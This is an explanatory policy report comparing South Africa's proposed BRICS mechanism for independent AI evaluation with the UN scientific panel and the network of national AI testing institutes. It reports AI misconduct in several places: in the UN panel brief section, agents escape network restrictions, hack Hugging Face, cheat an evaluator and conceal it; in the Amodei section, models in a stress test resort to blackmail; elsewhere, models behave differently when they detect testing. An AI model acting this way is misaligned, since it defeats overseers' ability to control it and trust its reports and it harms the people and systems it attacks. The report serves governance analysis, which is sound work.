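# South Africa's proposed BRICS mechanism for evaluating AI, compared with the UN scientific panel and the network of AI safety institutes

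## What South Africa proposed at the 2026 BRICS summit

On 13 September 2026, the second day of the 18th BRICS summit in New Delhi, South African President Cyril Ramaphosa proposed that the group create an international mechanism to evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) scientifically and independently. BRICS, an intergovernmental group named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, now has eleven members. Ramaphosa also proposed four related measures, including mandatory reporting of serious AI incidents and investment in developing countries' own AI.

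Two international bodies already do similar work. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) in August 2025 to assess research. In 2024, several governments linked their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced AI, in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network, since renamed, develops tests and runs them on models. It is hard to tell how closely a BRICS body would resemble either, because the proposal takes up only a few sentences of a speech that also covered vaccines, farming, cross-border payments and critical minerals.

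### The speech and its reasons

Ramaphosa was speaking in a session on "Shaping the Future for Inclusive Growth", according to *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), a report by the South African government's news agency, SAnews. *President Ramaphosa to participate in 18th BRICS Summit in India*, a notice the South African Presidency issued before the summit, listed this as a session with invited leaders, so the audience probably included people from outside the members' delegations.

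South Africa proposed that BRICS establish "an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI", according to Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026), which draws on the South African Broadcasting Corporation.

Ramaphosa began his argument for the proposal with the promise of AI in medicine, education, science and agriculture, and its possible use against poverty and inequality. He then asked the leaders to listen to warnings from the developers of the most powerful systems about advanced cyber operations, help with making biological weapons, systems that act on their own, manipulation, mass surveillance, lost jobs and, at the extreme, systems that people may find hard to control. He concluded that "human governance advances as rapidly as artificial intelligence itself" only if governments make sure it does.

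Ramaphosa credited this list of warnings to the companies' own people. A government without a large AI laboratory has few other sources for such a list and cannot easily check what the developers say. That is a fair argument for an independent evaluator, though Ramaphosa did not put it in quite those terms.

He did compare AI with aviation, pharmaceuticals, nuclear power and finance, where he said outside oversight is standard practice. The comparison is a strong argument for outside oversight of AI, but it would justify more than he proposed. An aviation authority can keep a new aircraft on the ground until its maker has shown that it is safe. A medicines regulator can keep a drug off the market, a nuclear regulator can withhold a licence, and a bank supervisor can order a bank to hold more capital. In all of these industries, inspectors work for or report to somebody with the power to refuse.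 A body for scientific evaluation would provide the inspection, but Ramaphosa's sentence does not give it, or anyone else, the power to refuse.

### The agreement with Dario Amodei

Ramaphosa named one ally from the industry, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. SAnews paraphrased what the two agree on as formal external checks, audits and government oversight. *South Africa's president calls for independent AI oversight mechanism under BRICS* (2026), a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu published in The Express Tribune, quotes the president as saying "government authority" for the last item. His wording is stronger than the paraphrase because authority implies that a government can give orders to an industry, while oversight can be limited to monitoring it and publishing the findings.

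Mzekandaba (2026), in *Ramaphosa warns against ‘reckless’ AI approach*, reported that Amodei had also published a proposal that same weekend to slow the technology's advance in the interest of public safety. That request is separate from the one for audits, and a company could accept either without the other. Ramaphosa's stated agreement was with the checks, the audits and the authority.

A BRICS mechanism also differs from Amodei's position, as Ramaphosa relayed it, which concerns what governments may demand of AI companies. The United States has the most direct authority over Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, which are American firms, but it is not in BRICS. BRICS members could set conditions for companies that sell in their own markets, but they would need national laws to do so, and Ramaphosa proposed a scientific mechanism.

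Recent events partly explain the timing of the speech, which Mzekandaba discussed alongside two disclosures. OpenAI had reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased model broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly said in August that the company would pause much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences. Anthropic had stress-tested 16 models and found that some resorted to blackmail to complete a task. The public learned of both findings from the developers. Mandatory reporting would require companies to disclose such behaviour, and independent evaluation would give someone else a chance to find it first.

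### The four accompanying measures

Ramaphosa wanted four measures to back the mechanism, and listed them in a single sentence.

- "Meaningful human-control principles" would presumably be rules that keep people able to direct an AI system and to stop it.
- "Mandatory reporting of serious incidents" would oblige someone, most likely developers or the companies that use their models, to tell an authority when a system has caused or nearly caused serious harm.
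- "Progressively stronger safeguards as capability increases" ties protection to power: the more a model can do, the more its developer must do to secure it.
- The investment in "sovereign AI capacity", meaning a country's own ability to build, run and check AI, is for developing economies.

The investment is to be "simultaneous". A likely reason is that a country that got the safeguards before the computing power would spend the interim policing other people's AI without having any of its own. The investment may well be the most attractive part of the package for many developing countries, and it is the only one of the four measures that costs governments a lot of money.

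In the remarks that the agencies reported, Ramaphosa did not explain what "backed by" means. The mechanism might receive the incident reports itself, or national regulators might receive them and pass on a summary. It might decide when a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards, or it might publish measurements and leave the decision to governments. The first option in each case would give BRICS something like a regulator, while the second would give it a scientific service with four policies running alongside it.

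### BRICS and its members

BRICS is a forum in which governments consult and cooperate on politics, economics, finance and exchanges between their peoples. SAnews' *BRICS to strengthen cooperation in ICTs* (2026) lists eleven members: Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia. India, which held the chair in 2026, says the eleven countries account for about 49.5% of the world's population, 40% of global output and 26% of global trade. In the declaration of their July 2025 summit, BRICS leaders welcomed Indonesia as a member, along with ten "partner countries", which take part in some of the group's work without being members (BRICS, 2025): Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam.

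Saudi Arabia's membership is less clear than the list suggests. The South African Presidency counted it as a full member before the summit, but when the members' parliaments met in New Delhi in October, the news agency IANS named ten member countries and left Saudi Arabia out. That may mean only that no Saudi delegation came. Its status would still matter for a new scientific body, because membership affects which governments can nominate experts and which have to pay.

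### What "evaluation" could mean

"Evaluation" can refer to two different activities. In research assessment, experts weigh published evidence and report what is known, without testing any models. In model evaluation, testers run an AI model through a set of tasks to measure its abilities, behaviour or the strength of its safeguards.

Advanced cyber operations, one of the dangers on Ramaphosa's list, can illustrate the difference between assessing research and evaluating a model. To assess research, suppose twenty researchers collect every published study on whether AI helps attackers break into computer networks. They set aside the badly designed studies, find that the good ones agree about professional hackers but disagree about beginners, and report how strong the evidence is for each group. To evaluate a model, say five engineers obtain one, build fifty mock networks with known weaknesses,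 and let the model attack them. It gets into 31 networks, but only four when they repeat the test with the developer's safeguards switched on.

The researchers' report covers a whole field and will stay useful for a while, but a government cannot use it to determine whether a model released last week is dangerous. The engineers can assess that, but their finding applies only to one model on the date of the test, and they must start again when the next version appears. Both reading the research and testing a model take experts and time, but testing also requires computing power and access to the model.

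Ramaphosa's wording leaves unclear whether the mechanism would test AI models or assess research. He spoke of the evaluation of "AI", not of AI models or systems, which sounds like a survey of the whole technology. The word "scientific" fits either activity. The surrounding measures suggest testing, because safeguards cannot grow with capability unless somebody measures the capability of particular models, and a review of published studies will usually arrive too late for that. The audits he endorsed in the same speech also suggest a close look at particular companies and products. On balance, the package makes more sense if it includes model evaluation, but this is an inference from context. His wording is equally consistent with a mechanism that only assesses research, or one that does both.

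Press reports have added some confusion by using different terms for the proposal. The summary of Mzekandaba's article for the South African site ITWeb describes South Africa as pushing for an "independent international panel", while the article itself uses "mechanism", as the speech does. Xinhua's headline calls the idea a framework, and SAnews chose "global oversight". "Panel" suggests a group of eminent scientists who meet and write reports, much as the UN panel does, so readers who see that word will naturally take the proposal for a copy of the UN panel. "Oversight" suggests powers, while "mechanism" is about the loosest term in diplomacy. For example, in the New Delhi Declaration, the joint text adopted at the same summit, the BRICS leaders welcomed the start of a "Global Mechanism" on the security of information technology, which is a standing UN forum where states talk to each other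 and does no testing.

### What Ramaphosa left open

Most of the mechanism's practical details are still undecided. In the reported remarks, Ramaphosa did not specify its members, seat, budget or legal form. BRICS is to establish an "international" mechanism, which could mean one for the eleven members, the members and their partners, or any country that wishes to join. Governments could sign a treaty and hire permanent staff, set up a working group of officials, or connect laboratories they already have.

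He also did not mention access to models, which would determine what a testing body could do. Anyone with enough computing power can download and test an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public. Outsiders can use or test a closed model only through its developer. Without agreements with developers, an evaluator could therefore study open-weight models in depth but would see little more of closed models than an ordinary customer does.

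Reports of the speech also leave unclear whether Ramaphosa meant "independent" of AI companies or of governments. The comparison with aviation and medicines implies independence from companies, which a government-funded body could achieve fairly easily. Independence from governments is harder, particularly where a member state has its own AI companies to protect.

### The New Delhi Declaration

The leaders adopted the declaration on 12 September, the first day of the summit, and Ramaphosa made his AI proposal the next day. The South African Presidency had expected the summit to end with the adoption. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced the declaration's unanimous adoption while closing a session on global governance and multilateralism, according to IANS's *New Delhi Declaration gives clear direction to shared resolve* (2026). BRICS adopts such texts by consensus, and members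 first had to negotiate over differences between Iran and the United Arab Emirates about the conflict in West Asia, according to Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026).

The declaration therefore cannot be a response to the speech. South African negotiators may have raised the idea while officials were drafting the declaration, but the proposal as Ramaphosa made it on the 13th is the position of one member.

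On AI, the leaders recognised "immense opportunities to stimulate economic growth and sustainable development for all", as quoted in Zhang's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). Prokerala's *India shows way forward on multipolar digital economy at BRICS Summit* (2026) summarises a Modern Diplomacy article that describes the declaration as placing AI within the group's development agenda, alongside nationally controlled digital systems and digital public infrastructure such as identity and payment services. In May, foreign ministers had also stressed AI's economic promise and the need for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*.

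The passages on information technology come closer to Ramaphosa's worries. SAnews quotes the leaders calling for joint efforts against malicious software, cybercrime, disinformation and deepfakes, and for supply chain security rules and standards that systems in different countries could share. These dangers come from people misusing digital tools, whereas Ramaphosa's list also includes machines that people cannot control.

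Near the start of the declaration, the leaders make two general commitments that could support opposite positions on the proposal. They reaffirm "the central role of the UN in the international system", according to the English text reproduced in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026). A government that thought the UN panel sufficient could cite that line against a separate BRICS body. In the next paragraph, the leaders ask for greater and more meaningful participation by developing countries in global decision-making, which a supporter could equally cite in favor of the proposal.

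Paragraph 15 of the declaration concerns another South African proposal for an international expert body. In the Chinese text, Xinhua's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (2026), the leaders express their determination to act together on inequality, then "take note" of a proposal by South Africa and Brazil for an international panel on the subject. In diplomatic usage, to "take note" of something is to acknowledge it without endorsing it. By contrast, the leaders "strongly support" the applications of Ethiopia and Iran to join the World Trade Organization. The inequality panel was only acknowledged even though it had two sponsors and nearly every member treats the subject as a priority. The AI mechanism had one declared sponsor on 13 September and touches on matters, such as access to companies' models, over which members have more reason to disagree, so it would be surprising if it won support more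 easily.

### After the summit

At the closing press briefing, Ramaphosa told reporters that what "really stood out" was the members' commitment to a multilateral system in which no country dominates, according to an SAnews report republished in allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). AI was not central to his account of the meeting in the remarks SAnews carried. In his earlier speech on AI, he had also backed a proposal by China's president, Xi Jinping, for a BRICS "AI ecosystem", but he did not say whether the evaluation mechanism would be part of it.

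On 27 October, representatives of the members' parliaments, including South Africa's, met in New Delhi and issued a joint statement. Its sentence on AI's opportunities, as quoted in Prokerala's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026), which carries the IANS report, repeats the leaders' September wording almost exactly. The parliamentarians also supported fairer access to AI resources, training, energy efficiency, reducing potential risks, and "safe, secure" development. The quoted passages don't include an evaluation mechanism. Of Ramaphosa's measures, the fourth is the closest to their call to strengthen members' digital sovereignty by building "resilient national technological ecosystems".

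This is weak evidence about the proposal's prospects, because parliaments do not decide what BRICS leaders set up, and such statements tend to reuse language that everyone has already accepted. The leaders are next due to meet in 2027, when China takes over the chair and hosts the 19th summit.

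## How the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report assess research

Two groups already assess AI research without testing models, and a BRICS body that only assessed research would be a third. The UN panel's 40 experts read published studies on all aspects of AI and report to governments. The second group writes the International AI Safety Report, which focuses on the abilities and risks of the most capable systems. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the panel and chairs the report.

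### The founding resolution

According to the website of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, governments first promised the panel in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024. The UN General Assembly set the panel's rules in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments and other interested parties discuss AI policy and hear from the panel.

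The panel's task is "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, so it can only assess studies that others have already done. It must give the UN one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs on single subjects when it thinks they are needed. Its remit excludes military AI, so its first report left out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse.

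Members of the UN panel serve for three years in a personal capacity, speaking for themselves and not for a government or employer. The UN Secretary-General publishes criteria and an open call, gives "due consideration" to government nominees, and recommends 40 people based on expertise and regional and gender balance. The General Assembly then appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, such as a university or company, and UN employees cannot serve. The first round had more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The 40 appointees come from 37 countries, and ten of the members are from BRICS countries.

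An earlier draft of the resolution included an independent committee to help oversee the selection of the panel's members. A later draft left it out and gave states a larger role, which the digital rights group Global Partners Digital (2025) called "a clear regression". The final rules are a compromise in which states make the final decision on the list, but a government's nominee still needs the Secretary-General's approval.

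Candidates must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, and it has no rule on when a member with a conflict should stand aside.

The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, which the Secretary-General must provide from existing resources. The panel relies on voluntary donations for everything else, and the UN must make these donations public. Its donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation.

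This arrangement is fragile for a body meant to be permanent. Bengio asked governments to pay for more in-person meetings at a General Assembly briefing in June 2026, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026), an automatic transcript. The Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms of reference during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, more than a year before the first members' terms end.

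### The vote on the members

The Assembly would probably have appointed the members without a vote too, but the United States asked for a recorded vote. On 12 February 2026, 117 countries voted for the Secretary-General's list, the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour, Newsday reported.

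The American delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate anything, so her complaint about regulation applies better to the Dialogue, where governments might one day agree on rules. The objection is still a bad sign for South Africa's proposal, because a government that objects to 40 people reviewing published papers is unlikely to encourage American companies to open their models to testers from a group that includes China, Russia and Iran.

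Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the member Russia had nominated. Its delegate said this expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject one without withholding its support from the rest.

Other delegates said what they expected of the panel. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, regretted the vote and asked for those countries to be included fairly in AI governance. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own AI skills and infrastructure) as a "core issue". Britain's delegate asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing disagreements.

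### From published studies to the Global Dialogue

The panel held its first meeting on 3 March and had to have a report ready by July. Bengio described the process to the General Assembly on 19 June. The members formed seven working groups:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
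- culture, personal autonomy and children
- management, governance and reliability

Members ranked the groups and joined those where they thought they could contribute most. A volunteer in each group kept the drafting on schedule but had no more say over the text than other members. Everyone could read the other groups' drafts and sit in on their meetings. After a three-day session in Madrid in April, volunteers from all seven groups formed a small editorial team to make urgent decisions.

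The evidence came from 386 listed references. Many are academic papers, some not yet peer-reviewed. Others are statistics from international organisations, figures from research groups such as Epoch AI, and documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Staff from the UN University helped with drafting and editing, and answered to the panel on matters of substance. The panel's members held more than 60 online meetings. They have not yet set up a regular way of consulting outside experts, though Bengio told the Assembly that they might.

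The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its members share a "broad consensus" on the contents but need not endorse every point. Ressa told the Assembly that governments were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. The report's claims are therefore fairly safe to rely on, but readers cannot tell which stronger claims the members dropped or how many members wanted to keep them.

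Five days later the report went to the first Global Dialogue, which El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Under the resolution, a Dialogue lasts up to two days and consists of a plenary with a segment for senior government figures, a presentation of the panel's report, and themed discussions. The co-chairs then write a summary. Participants don't have to adopt anything, and governments don't have to respond to the panel's findings.

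The next round could have more effect, because governments will have the panel's findings in front of them for the first time while they negotiate a text. The panel's first full annual report is due at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The co-chairs of that Dialogue must hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance.

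### The findings and the gaps

The panel concluded that AI has improved faster than people's ability to measure or govern it. In 16 months, the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45%. Power over AI is also concentrated. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. Private companies produced 91% of the notable new models in 2025. The panel also cited a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions on governing AI.

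In its pages on evaluation, the panel found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the results developers choose to share. Without the kind of independent assessment that exists for medicines and aircraft, it said, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Ramaphosa compared AI with the same two industries ten weeks later. The panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and that the institutions for independent assessment "remain embryonic".

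Better access would not solve everything, because the tests themselves have problems that any new evaluator would face. A model may have memorised the answers during training. Many older tests are now so easy that they no longer distinguish between very good models. Some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are harder to test than chatbots.

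The members also listed questions they could not answer with confidence. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the American occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. Nobody knows how far AI helps non-state groups to make biological weapons, or under what conditions it could lead to an engineered pandemic. The panel counted more than 40 kinds of governance instrument, from binding laws to company promises, and found little evidence about whether they work.

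Much of the evidence comes from rich, English-speaking countries. Economic studies lean towards large firms and formal employment, and AI tests cover only a small fraction of the world's languages. A BRICS body that only assessed existing research would run into the same gaps. Filling them would require paying for new studies in the places researchers have neglected.

### What "non-prescriptive" rules out

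The resolution requires the annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel may tell governments what the evidence shows and what options they have, but not which option to choose.

At the launch on 1 July, an Al Jazeera reporter asked the co-chairs why they had not recommended an international body to analyse new models before release, an idea similar to the one Ramaphosa would propose in September. According to UN Transcripts, Bengio replied, "Our role is not to make recommendations." He argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it did not prescribe policy. She did list options for governments to consider, including independent assessment, national and regional AI safety institutes, and incident reporting.

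Some passages in the panel's report could be read as recommendations. The panel calls a move from moderating content to regulating the design of whole systems the "most urgent governance shift required", and describes a UN-based platform for talks between developers, states and scientists as "one promising option". South Africa can quote the panel's account of what is missing, but because of the rule against recommendations, it cannot expect the panel to endorse a BRICS mechanism as the remedy.

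Some critics think this restraint goes too far. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* credits the panel with confronting the concentration of computing power, data and talent, but faults it for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control over them. Such recommendations would have exceeded the panel's mandate, so the criticism applies more to the resolution than to the panel. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) objects that the UN deals with the consequences of advanced AI but has no oversight where companies build it. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted in the 1950s after deciding that each was better off seeing what the other was doing. A similar agency for AI would need inspectors with a right of entry, which no government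 has offered the UN.

### The brief on the OpenAI incident

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, eight days after Ramaphosa's speech. The brief concerns the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. According to the brief, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions between May and July. They communicated across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised systems at both companies, all without a human directing the individual steps.

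The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew two lessons from this in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that today's training methods can produce agents that have their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they are doing. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it warned that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

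The brief also shows the limits of the panel's access. The panel's members relied on the two companies' disclosures, wider research and an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The panel has no power to test a model, enter a laboratory or demand documents from a company. The resolution mentions the private sector only once, as a possible donor. A company could show the panel its records or refuse without breaking any rule. Either way, the panel's mandate would be to analyse research, not to run an investigation.

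Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected to the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the agents did what anyone should expect of a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak restrictions. They attribute the failure to the company that built and ran the test, and argue that talk of agents with motives shifts the blame from the company to the machine. They would rather governments held companies liable.

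The panel had partly anticipated this. In the brief, its members explain that words such as "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which results from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. They also discuss liability, but think it would be hard to prove what caused a harm or to define reasonable care. The two explanations are compatible, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. An agent can learn in training to break rules, and a company can also be careless about where it lets that agent run. Finding out how much each contributed would require OpenAI's training records and logs, which the panel had no right to see.

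### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel and came from a different group of governments. Countries at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, agreed to support it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, ahead of the AI Action Summit in France, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Bengio's team published two short updates in October and November 2025 and a second full edition in February 2026.

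About 100 experts contribute to each edition of the International AI Safety Report. Around 30 governments, along with the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, have nominated people to an advisory panel that comments on the drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The British government provides the secretariat, and no assembly of states votes on who writes the report. This avoids the kind of dispute the UN had in February, but it gives the writers a weaker claim to speak to all governments, and the project will last only as long as its sponsors support it.

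The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. In a UK government press release, Bengio described it as a common basis for understanding such models' "capabilities, risks and possible mitigations". The UN panel covers the same topics, as well as farming, schools, employment, culture and children. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), when Bengio was asked in February 2026 what had changed since the report's first edition, he pointed to the rapid rise of agents that work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another. The UN panel's first brief, seven months later, was about agents.

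The two projects overlap heavily on safety. The UN panel cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report for several of its main points, including the reliance on developers' goodwill and the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before the evidence is clear or wait until it may be too late. In this area the panel has largely passed on the report's conclusions to a wider audience. That has some value, because 40 people appointed by the General Assembly, including Russian, Chinese and Iranian members, have now put their names to them. However, it is not an independent check of the evidence, and the shared chairman further reduces its independence.

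### Independence, priorities and speed

A week after the panel's preliminary report came out, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism of it, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They accept that the panel's members are honest but argue that the panel has not shown that it is independent of industry or of states. The donors' names are public, but the amounts and conditions of their donations are not, and neither are the members' declarations of interest. The panel has also not explained how it settles disagreements or chooses its priorities, which is roughly what Britain asked it to do in February. Virginia Dignum herself sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

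Each member of the UN panel has promised, as a UN expert on mission, not to take instructions from any government or other source. The panel had full discretion over the contents of its report, whereas governments approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. Ressa told the General Assembly that the members had felt the influence of governments and of an industry-funded field, and had "held the line". But outsiders cannot check these assurances. Publishing the members' declarations of interest and a rule for handling disagreements would take very little effort, and a BRICS body could do both from the start.

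Tucker and her colleagues' point about evidence is harder to answer. The panel warns that developers assess their own models, yet it relies on benchmark scores and other figures from developers or groups close to them. The panel could grade this evidence more openly, but it cannot replace it. As long as companies control access to the best models, a body that only reads research will depend on what those companies publish or allow others to test.

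The critics also ask why the panel gave so much space to the most advanced models and catastrophic risk, and so little to the harms of existing systems. They suspect that it followed the interests of its most prominent members. Bengio had described the opposite pressure in May, in remarks published by The Millennium Project (2026), a futures think tank. He said most members worried more about current harms, inequality and human rights, and there was "pushback" against more hypothetical dangers. He expected the report to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow. The report mentioned both, and the September brief was entirely about loss of control. The panel has not published an account of how it sets its priorities, so outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence changed the members' minds or the co-chair's view prevailed.

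The UN panel works quickly for an international scientific body. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations essay *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that older bodies give governments a formal part in the process and take years to finish a report. The UN panel wrote its preliminary report in about a month and a half. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack (Booth 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*), and the panel's brief appeared exactly two months later.

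Governments sometimes have to decide much faster than that. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce made Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, then reversed the order after 18 days, before the panel had published anything. The panel can use thematic briefs to respond between annual reports, but only after someone else has investigated and published.

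## How the network of national AI institutes tests models

Government AI safety institutes test AI models themselves, whereas the UN panel can only review such tests. The network lets the institutes compare methods by running the same tests on the same models. So far, they have learned more from these joint exercises about how testing goes wrong than about how safe any model is. A BRICS evaluator would face many of the same problems.

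### What an AI safety institute does

Britain set up the first institute, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), inside its science ministry in November 2023. Its staff study what advanced AI can do and how it affects society, and develop and test ways to reduce the risks. In a recent comparison of hacking ability, they found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

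The institute also tests some models before release, if the developers agree. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Each institute does such work for its own government, while the network's joint exercises have mostly used models that anyone can download.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, governments agreed to build the network. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the signatories as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. According to the UK government, the signatories wanted their institutes to align their work on research, standards and testing.

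Germany and Italy never took up their places in the network. In September 2024 the American government announced that Kenya, which had not signed in Seoul, would be the last founding member, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

The members first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States in the chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists the three subjects they picked: the risks of synthetic content (such as deepfakes), the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content at the same time.

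### A new name without "safety"

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, meant to build public trust and so help people adopt AI. The trade news service MLex pointed out the omission of "safety" in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*.

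The two most prominent members had already dropped "safety" from their own names. Britain's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of NIST, the American standards agency, which takes part in the network because it wants technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). China, Russia and Iran are in BRICS, and their governments will probably assume that the last phrase refers to them.

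The joint testing changed little when the network was renamed. Members had used it to improve their methods from the beginning, and their first exercise included school arithmetic. But the network's agenda has narrowed. All the guidance it has published since the renaming is about evaluation, and none of it mentions synthetic content, which received the first funding.

The network has the same members in 2026 as at its launch: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. None of the nine countries belongs to BRICS. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference, and released their first guidance document. They plan to write more, with particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

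Since then some members have also worked in pairs. About 30 people from the Japanese and South Korean institutes held a first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October (春夏冬, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*, 2026). On 13 October Britain and Canada agreed to share information on the risks of the most advanced models and to explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

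### One model, three different scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and their technical staff met weekly to discuss the tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes three public tests. GSM8K consists of primary-school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 measures reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to check whether the model makes something up. MMMLU compares performance in 14 languages.

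The institutes tested the model on GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 to find out whether three competent teams would get the same result. They knew these benchmarks were too easy to reveal anything new about the model. At first, the teams got different results.

| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
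| Britain | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
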